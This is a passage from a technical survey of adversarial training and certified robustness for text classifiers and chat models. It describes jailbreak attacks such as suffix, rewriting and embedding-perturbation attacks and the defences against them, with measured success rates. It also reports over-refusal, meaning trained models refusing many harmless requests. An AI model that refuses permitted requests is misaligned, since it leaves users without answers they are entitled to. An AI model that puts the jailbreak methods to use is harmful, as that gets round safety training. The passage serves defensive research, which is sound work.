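In those cases the model receives the same input as it would for the original, so the attack can shift at most 19% of the votes. A label with 75% of the votes keeps at least 56% and still wins. With three replaced words, the attack could shift 28%, and the certificate fails.

This works for any replacement words, so the defender does not need the attacker's list of replacements. The certificate even covers changing "good" to "bad", which may be too much robustness. The model must also make predictions from only a tenth of the text.

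Deletion extends the idea to edit distance. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) used it in *CERT-ED* to certify text classifiers. The defender deletes each token with probability $p$ and closes the gaps. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the original tokens all disappear from the clean text with probability $p^r$, and the replacements all disappear from the attacked text with the same probability. What remains then follows the same distribution in both cases, so the attack can shift at most $1-p^r$ of the votes. A label with a share $\mu$ of the votes is safe if

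$$\mu-(1-p^r)>\tfrac12.$$

Insertions and deletions shift the votes by less, so the condition covers any $r$ edits. With $\mu=0.95$, the certificate covers five edits at $p=0.9$ but none at $p=0.5$, so the defender has to discard most of the text to get a useful guarantee. The defender can only estimate $\mu$ from a sample of copies, which requires running the model many times and leaves a small chance of a false certificate.

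*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids the voting by training convolutional classifiers so that one character edit can change the output by only a limited amount. If an edit can reduce the lead of the top class by at most 1, for example, a lead of 2.5 survives any two edits. Each certificate needs only a single run of the model. On AG's News, the method certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. One or two typing errors are a very small change, so certificates for characters lag far behind those for listed synonyms.

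### Robust text encoders without labels

Two methods combine contrastive learning with word substitution. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) continues BERT's pretraining on unlabelled texts. For each text, an attack finds the word whose embedding has the largest gradient of the contrastive loss. It generates replacements with BERT, filters them using counter-fitted vectors, and keeps the one that moves the text's representation furthest in the direction that raises the loss. After several rounds of this, training pulls the altered text's representation back towards the original's, much as RoCL does with images.

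They then fine-tuned the whole model on clean labelled texts. The table gives the success rates of attacks on the result, with adversarial fine-tuning for comparison:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | TextFooler, AG's News | TextFooler, IMDB | PWWS, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Clean | 87.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Contrastive, back-translated views | Clean | 84.6% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| Contrastive, adversarial views | Clean | 80.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
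| None added | Adversarial, with labels | 25.1% | 75.3% | 79.1% |
| Contrastive, adversarial views | Adversarial, with labels | 23.5% | 74.4% | 77.6% |

Training used neither TextFooler nor PWWS, so the protection carries over to attacks not seen in training. Natural accuracy barely changed. But adversarial fine-tuning with labels helped far more than contrastive pretraining, which added only one or two points when the two were combined. The unlabelled texts also had to resemble those in the task. After pretraining on DBpedia instead of film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 95.7% of IMDB reviews.

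Wu and Yeung (2023), in *SCAT*, report larger gains. SCAT makes two views of a text by replacing random tokens with random words from the vocabulary. It then alters one view further, ranking the words by the gradient of the contrastive loss and choosing among BERT's filtered suggestions at random. Training pulls all three versions together. Wu and Yeung freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on top. These are the accuracies for BERT on AG's News:

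| Training | Natural | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack, antonyms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | 95.3% | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Contrastive, two random views | 92.5% | 38.1% | 52.2% |
| Contrastive, three random views | 92.7% | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| SCAT, attacking random positions | 92.1% | 41.5% | 61.9% |
| SCAT | 92.2% | 45.1% | 58.7% |

SCAT nearly triples accuracy under TextFooler, but little of the gain comes from its adversarial search. Training with a third random view and no search comes within a percentage point of SCAT under TextFooler, and under BERT-Attack, attacking random positions works better than ranking positions by gradient. The search helps more for a transformer trained from scratch, which reaches 25.4% accuracy under TextFooler with SCAT and 19.7% with three random views.

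Freezing the encoder may explain part of the difference from Meng and colleagues' results, since fine-tuning all the weights can undo robustness gained in pretraining. The two experiments also used different views and attack settings, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

CLIP's text encoder raises the same problem, because TeCoA and FARE protect only the image encoder. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, introduced LEAF, which applies FARE's idea to captions. With $g_0$ for a frozen copy of the text encoder and $d$ for the edit distance between two texts, it minimises

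$$\mathbb{E}\max_{d(x,x')\le k}\|g(x')-g_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

LEAF's search tries character changes at only a sample of positions, which keeps it fast enough for large models but means the result is not a certificate. Like FARE, LEAF trains with a single consistency term with fixed targets, so it needs no labels. It improved classification of attacked texts without further training on the task, and it made image generators that rely on CLIP's text encoder less sensitive to altered prompts. The trained text encoder can also be combined with a robust image encoder because its vectors for clean captions stay close to the originals.

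### Defences without the attacker's word list

Most of these experiments let the defender train on the attacker's synonyms. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed this advantage and compared eleven defences under the same rules. The attacker could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG's News or 10% on IMDB. The number of model runs was also capped. Some of the results for BERT on AG's News were:

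| Training | Natural | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial texts added to the data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| The same, with blended examples (MixADA) | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

Adding adversarial texts to the training data roughly doubled accuracy under the TextFooler attack, but the model still got most attacked texts wrong. Among the certified methods, RanMASK, which randomly masks words, did best. The others relied on knowing which synonyms an attacker could use.

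A variant of FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings and uses no word list, performed best overall. Li and colleagues created this variant, FreeLB++, by letting the search take more steps and move further from the original text. On AG's News, FreeLB++ beat RanMASK by 13.6 points under the TextFooler attack and raised natural accuracy by 0.6 points. Altinisik and colleagues had found that embedding perturbations gave almost no protection, but they used a very small radius. The two results are consistent if the radius has to be large for embedding perturbations to protect against real substitutions.

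The benchmark is not entirely independent, since its authors proposed FreeLB++ and three of them had worked on DNE. It also limits the attacker, which makes every defence look stronger than it would against an attacker with more time.

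## Adversarial training of generative language models

A generative language model writes free text instead of picking from a fixed list of classes. Two good replies to the same question may not share a sentence, so requiring the output never to change would make no sense for most requests. Researchers have therefore concentrated on harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, which a chatbot should refuse however the user words them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In adversarial training, a reference answer, usually a refusal, replaces the class label used for classifiers.

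Training on real jailbreaks is slow. R2D2, an early method of this kind, needed about 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) instead used continuous adversarial training, which perturbed the prompt's embeddings with ten gradient steps and took 20 passes.

### The objective

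Each example in the harmful dataset has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a safe answer $s$. Write $e(x)$ for the embeddings of the request. The search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, and it may move each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\text{ for every token }i}\log p_\theta\big(h\,|\,e(x)+\delta\big).$$

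Training then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,h)}\Big[-\log p_\theta\big(s\,|\,e(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p_\theta\big(h\,|\,e(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big].$$

The first term rewards a refusal under attack, and the second penalises the harmful answer. The third, the utility term, trains the model on good answers $y$ to ordinary requests from a separate dataset. In their experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues always used "Sorry, I can't do that." as $s$.

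The second term has no lower bound. If the harmful answer's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the term drops by $\ln10\approx2.3$, whereas raising the refusal's probability from 0.2 to 1 lowers the loss by only $\ln5\approx1.6$. Training could therefore mainly suppress an answer that the model would hardly ever give anyway. To prevent this, Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs beyond which the first two terms have almost no effect on the weights.

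### Comparison with TRADES

| | TRADES | Continuous adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean term | Loss on the true label of each clean input | Loss on a good answer to each ordinary request |
| Perturbed term | Difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of an input | Loss on a refusal minus loss on a harmful answer, for perturbed harmful requests |
| Reference for the perturbed term | The model's own clean output | A refusal written in advance |
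| What the search increases | The perturbed term itself | The probability of one harmful answer |

For harmful requests, the model's own response to the unperturbed prompt is often a bad training target. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) found in *MixAT* that the chat model Zephyr-7B complied with 85% of undisguised harmful requests. A consistency term like ALUM's would have trained it to keep complying when those requests were perturbed.

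The search also doesn't quite match the loss, because it raises the probability of $h$ and ignores $s$. It can therefore miss a perturbation that makes a refusal unlikely without making $h$ likely. And $h$ is only one of many harmful texts, so a model that gives it a low probability may still produce another.

The largest difference from TRADES is that the two terms average over different inputs. Both terms of TRADES average over the same inputs, so they correspond to two parts of the robust error. Suppose a chatbot complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests when asked directly, and with another 20 only under attack. Its failure rate under attack is 30%, which splits into 10% and 20% in the same way. The utility term measures neither part, because it concerns ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero on the harmful requests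 but would be useless. No identity connects the utility term to the failure rate, so choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how many refused ordinary requests to accept in exchange for blocking one jailbreak.

CAPO, a second method by Xhonneux and colleagues, drops the ordinary requests and ties the model to a frozen copy of its original self, $p_0$. It computes

$$m=\log\frac{p_\theta(s\,|\,e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(s\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\,|\,e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(h\,|\,x)}$$

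and minimises the average of $\big(m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is $m=2$. Under attack, the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should then be $e^2\approx7.4$ times what they were in the original model without an attack, and no higher. A smaller $\beta$ demands a larger shift, and in the experiments it gave more robust but less useful models. CAPO is closer to TRADES because it compares perturbed and clean outputs for the same request, although it aims for a fixed difference between them instead of none.

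### The methods of 2024

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. Before training, a suffix attack, which adds text to the end of a request, succeeded on 75% of them with Zephyr-7B. After continuous adversarial training, it succeeded on none. The perturbations were small, with $\varepsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding, yet the protection carried over to attacks made of real text. The perturbations seem essential, since running CAPO on Gemma without them brought no robustness. But a rewriting attack, in which another model rephrases the request, still succeeded 77.5% of the time on Mistral-7B.

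Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. Casper and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted version, which pushes the model away from the desired output but not toward any particular harmful one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer and applied it at four layers spread through the network. They argue that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove an unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. In their comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

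On Llama-3-8B, the most successful of six attacks worked 49% of the time before training. Much of the improvement came from refusal training without an adversary, which reduced the rate to 14%. Adding perturbations to both the embeddings and the activations reduced it to 7%. The perturbations increased the computation ninefold, still a tiny fraction of what R2D2 needs. They also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand.

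### Stronger tests

An average over attacks can hide weaknesses because different attacks succeed on different requests. Dékány and colleagues therefore counted a request as a failure if the model complied with it when asked directly or under any of six attacks. This measure is closer to robust error than an average is.

The 2024 methods did much worse on this measure. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported success rates of at most 10% for each of three attacks on their Zephyr model. In the new tests, one of those three, a rewriting attack, succeeded on 42.5% of the requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 70%. For the latent method's published Llama-3 model, no single attack succeeded on more than 25% of the requests, but at least one succeeded on 40%. When Dékány and colleagues retrained that model with the published code, the 40% rose to 67.5%.

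The results weaken further when an attacker can regenerate answers, since only one needs to be harmful. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Sampling ten answers to each harmful prompt at higher temperatures left the average success rate almost unchanged but made it more likely that at least one of the ten was harmful.

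### Adding rephrased requests

Training on small balls around the original requests leaves out requests with quite different wording. MixAT moves the balls. With $R(x)$ for a set of rephrasings of the harmful request, its perturbation set is

$$\{e(x')+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A language model rephrases the requests, and a gradient search then finds the worst perturbation around the chosen rephrasing. By default, half of the training batches use rephrased requests and half use the originals.

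Training against both parts of the attack works far better than training against either alone. With Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests after training on rephrasings alone and on 67.5% after training on perturbed embeddings alone. Alternating between the two reduced this to 22.5%, and perturbing the rephrasings themselves reduced it to 15%. This last improvement is the least certain, since it is a drop from nine failures to six on 40 test requests. Six failures out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%.

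The next table covers four models. Each cell gives the result without adversarial training, then with continuous adversarial training, then with MixAT. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests, many of which look dangerous at first sight, and MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations, here out of 100:

| Model | At least one attack succeeded | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
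| Zephyr-7B | 100% / 67.5% / 15% | 98.8% / 50.0% / 74.0% | 61.4 / 53.7 / 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% / 82.5% / 25% | 98.0% / 48.4% / 40.0% | 73.3 / 65.7 / 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% / 92.5% / 15% | 99.2% / 52.4% / 40.4% | 85.3 / 71.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% / 82.5% / 7.5% | 98.8% / 42.0% / 47.2% | 85.4 / 72.4 / 70.3 |

MixAT makes all four models clearly more robust than continuous training does, and it is cheaper because it needs fewer steps. Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about \$11, compared with \$20 for continuous training and \$192 for R2D2. Using suffix attacks in a tenth of the training examples halved the failure rate on Zephyr to 7.5% but raised the cost nearly eightfold.

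Adversarial training needs new attacks as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the adversarial examples before adversarial training began, the failure rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. Yoo and Qi had found the same weakness in text classifiers, which resisted old adversarial texts but not new ones.

### Refusing harmless requests

After MixAT, three of the four models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests (third column of the table). This spread of refusals from harmful to harmless prompts is called over-refusal.

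Common benchmarks can miss excessive refusal. The MMLU score of Qwen2.5-32B fell only from 81.1% to 80.7% with MixAT, while its XSTest score halved. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests usually leave out the template that marks a user's message to a chat model as part of a conversation. A model may therefore refuse most of what users ask and still score well.

Zephyr trained with R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse blunt commands, the form most harmful requests took in its training data, rather than harmful requests in general. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also accepted politely worded harmful requests. To measure this, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the blunt style. The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them, compared with 72.5% for CAPO and 97.5% for continuous adversarial training. These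 requests were easy, however, and the same continuously trained model answered only 50.8% of the XSTest requests when Dékány and colleagues tested it.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as ambiguity. A model has to consider a dangerous reading of a request without letting that reading determine its answer. A single stock refusal gives the model little practice at this, because the wording is the same for plainly harmful and borderline requests.

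Developers can adjust MixAT's balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT stores its changes in an adapter, a small separate set of weights, so multiplying the adapter by a constant strengthens or weakens their effect. Dékány and colleagues tried constants from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse far too often. The constant plays a role similar to $1/\lambda$ in TRADES, but changing it doesn't require retraining.

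### Harder examples and cheaper training

The usual objective averages the loss over all harmful requests, so a few bad failures can disappear among many successes. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give the worst examples more weight. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attack as it is and replaces the average of the losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$ with

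$$c\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/c}\Big),$$

plus a term that limits how uneven the weights become. An example's influence is then proportional to $e^{L_i/c}$. Take three examples with losses of 0, 0 and 2. At $c=10$, the third has 38% of the influence, close to an equal share, and at $c=1$ it has 79%. WARDEN either learns $c$ along with the model or recalculates it at every step.

The results depend heavily on the model. On Mistral-7B, adding the version of WARDEN that recalculates $c$ to CAPO lowered the average success of four kinds of attack prompt from 44% to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of the 40 blunt harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the same combination lowered attack success from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B, adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered attack success from 3.1% to 1.25% and raised the share of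 harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%. WARDEN's gains may be smaller in a wider test, because none of the four kinds of prompt was an iterative rewriting attack, which did the most damage to continuously trained models in the tests by Dékány and colleagues.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for latent adversarial training in two ways. They freeze the model and train only a small correction to its activations, confined to a few directions. They also compute the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed. Together these changes cut computation per step by 29.6% on average, but by only 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models.

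He and colleagues tested language models turned into classifiers, so labels were available and the experiments did not depend on refusals. On film reviews, a suffix attack succeeded on 2% of texts with full latent training of Llama-3.1-8B and on 15% with the method that needs less compute. On a smaller model, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when only the last token was corrected, compared with 26% when the last 20 tokens were corrected. Attention lets the later layers read the earlier, uncorrected positions, so an attack can bypass a correction at one token.

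### Why perturbed embeddings might protect against changed text

A ball around a token's embedding with a radius of 5% of the embedding's length is unlikely to contain another token's embedding, so it is unclear why training on perturbations within such balls should help against real jailbreaks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result about this question for a much simpler model.

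Their model learns from its prompt, like the models in the Kumano papers. The prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. Each input is a random Gaussian vector, and the answer is $y=w\cdot x$, where the weights $w$ differ between tasks. The model multiplies every input by a trainable embedding matrix $E$ and then applies one layer of linear attention.

In training, the adversary may move each embedded example $Ex_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. In testing, it may move the original inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a suffix attack. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ be the singular values of $E$, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under attack is at most

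$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The bound on the damage from changed inputs falls as the radius $\varepsilon$ in the embedding space grows. For example, if $E$ has exactly two singular values, both equal to 1, the ratio $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ is 1 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 0.12 at $\varepsilon=2$.

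We can expect a connection in this model because moving an input by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$. Every attack on the inputs is therefore also an attack on the embeddings, and perturbing the embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$ covers it if $\varepsilon \ge \sigma_{\max}\rho$.

### What the theorem leaves out

The $O(1)$ term does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows, so the bound can hold even for a useless model. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained weights shows that, for a fixed $E$, the prediction goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero ignores the examples, so its expected loss is half the variance of the correct answer with or without an attack. Kumano and colleagues found that their model also stopped making useful predictions when the training adversary was too strong. The decreasing bound therefore does not show that a larger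 radius gives a better model. Training also sets $E$, so the singular values may change with $\varepsilon$.

Several premises separate the theorem from a chatbot:

- It covers linear attention, not the softmax attention of ordinary language models.
- The task is to predict a number. There is no harmful answer to aim for and no refusal to fall back on.
- The adversary alters worked examples but never the query, whereas a jailbreak often rewrites the request itself.
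- The trained weights minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself, and training starts from weights of a particular form.
- The embedding may not have more dimensions than the input. This is harmless, since language models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in an embedding.

The theorem also does not model discrete text, because its inputs are vectors of real numbers that can move by any amount. Fu and Wang argue that the two cases are similar because looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. They are right about the lookup, and an adversary that could move a one-hot vector by $\sqrt2$ in any direction could make every possible token swap, so discreteness by itself would only weaken the adversary. But the proof averages over Gaussian inputs, which are very different from one-hot vectors.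 It also does not show whether the small radii that developers use are large enough to cover a token swap.

### A penalty on uneven embeddings

The bound suggests a way to improve training. Compare an embedding matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 to one with two singular values of 2, at $\varepsilon=1$. The ratio is $82/2=41$ for the first and $32/17\approx1.9$ for the second. If all $d$ singular values are equal, the ratio can never exceed $d$. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their spread,

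$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^d(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. They call the method ER-CAT and tested it on six chat models. Each cell below gives the result without adversarial training, with continuous adversarial training, and with ER-CAT. Usefulness is the rate at which a judge model preferred the answers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length:

| Model | Average success of six attacks | Usefulness |
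|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

Compared with the other kind of adversarial training, ER-CAT made Vicuna much more useful but slightly less robust to attacks, and Llama-2 more robust but slightly less useful. It made Llama-3.1 and Gemma less useful and, on average, slightly less robust. Both kinds of training made every model less useful than the original, and the loss was severe for Mistral.

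The experiment cannot show that the penalty caused the gains, because Fu and Wang also changed the weight on the adversarial loss, using $\alpha=0.5$ for continuous training and $\alpha=0.1$ for ER-CAT. A lower weight would probably preserve usefulness even without the penalty. Varying $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 on two models had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. Running ordinary continuous training at $\alpha=0.1$ would help show whether the penalty caused the gains. The penalty adds at most two or three minutes to runs of about six to sixteen minutes.

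### An adversary without a perturbation set

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a language model that continues a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence. The aim was to train a classifier that would reject every continuation in which a character is injured. Adversaries attacking the classifier could write anything they liked.

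Without a perturbation set, an adversarial example can't inherit its label from an original text, so people had to decide whether each example described an injury. This approach avoids the problem of word lists that replace "good" with "bad", but human labels are expensive and nobody can compute a worst case over all possible stories.

Contractors attacked the classifier in several rounds, first by hand and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on the examples found so far. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure before adversarial training and 26 minutes afterwards. Without it, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The remaining failures also tended to be milder, with injuries that the text implied but did not describe.

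Doubling the time needed to find a failure was progress, but at 26 minutes each, one contractor would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. The team later needed only about 40 minutes to write a plainly violent continuation that the final classifier rated as safe. Redwood Research concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal and suggested training on more blatant failures and updating the model more often.

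The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could keep generating sentences until one passed. Raters preferred the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality. A chatbot that refuses a quarter of harmless requests can't make up for it this way, because its users want answers to the particular questions they asked.
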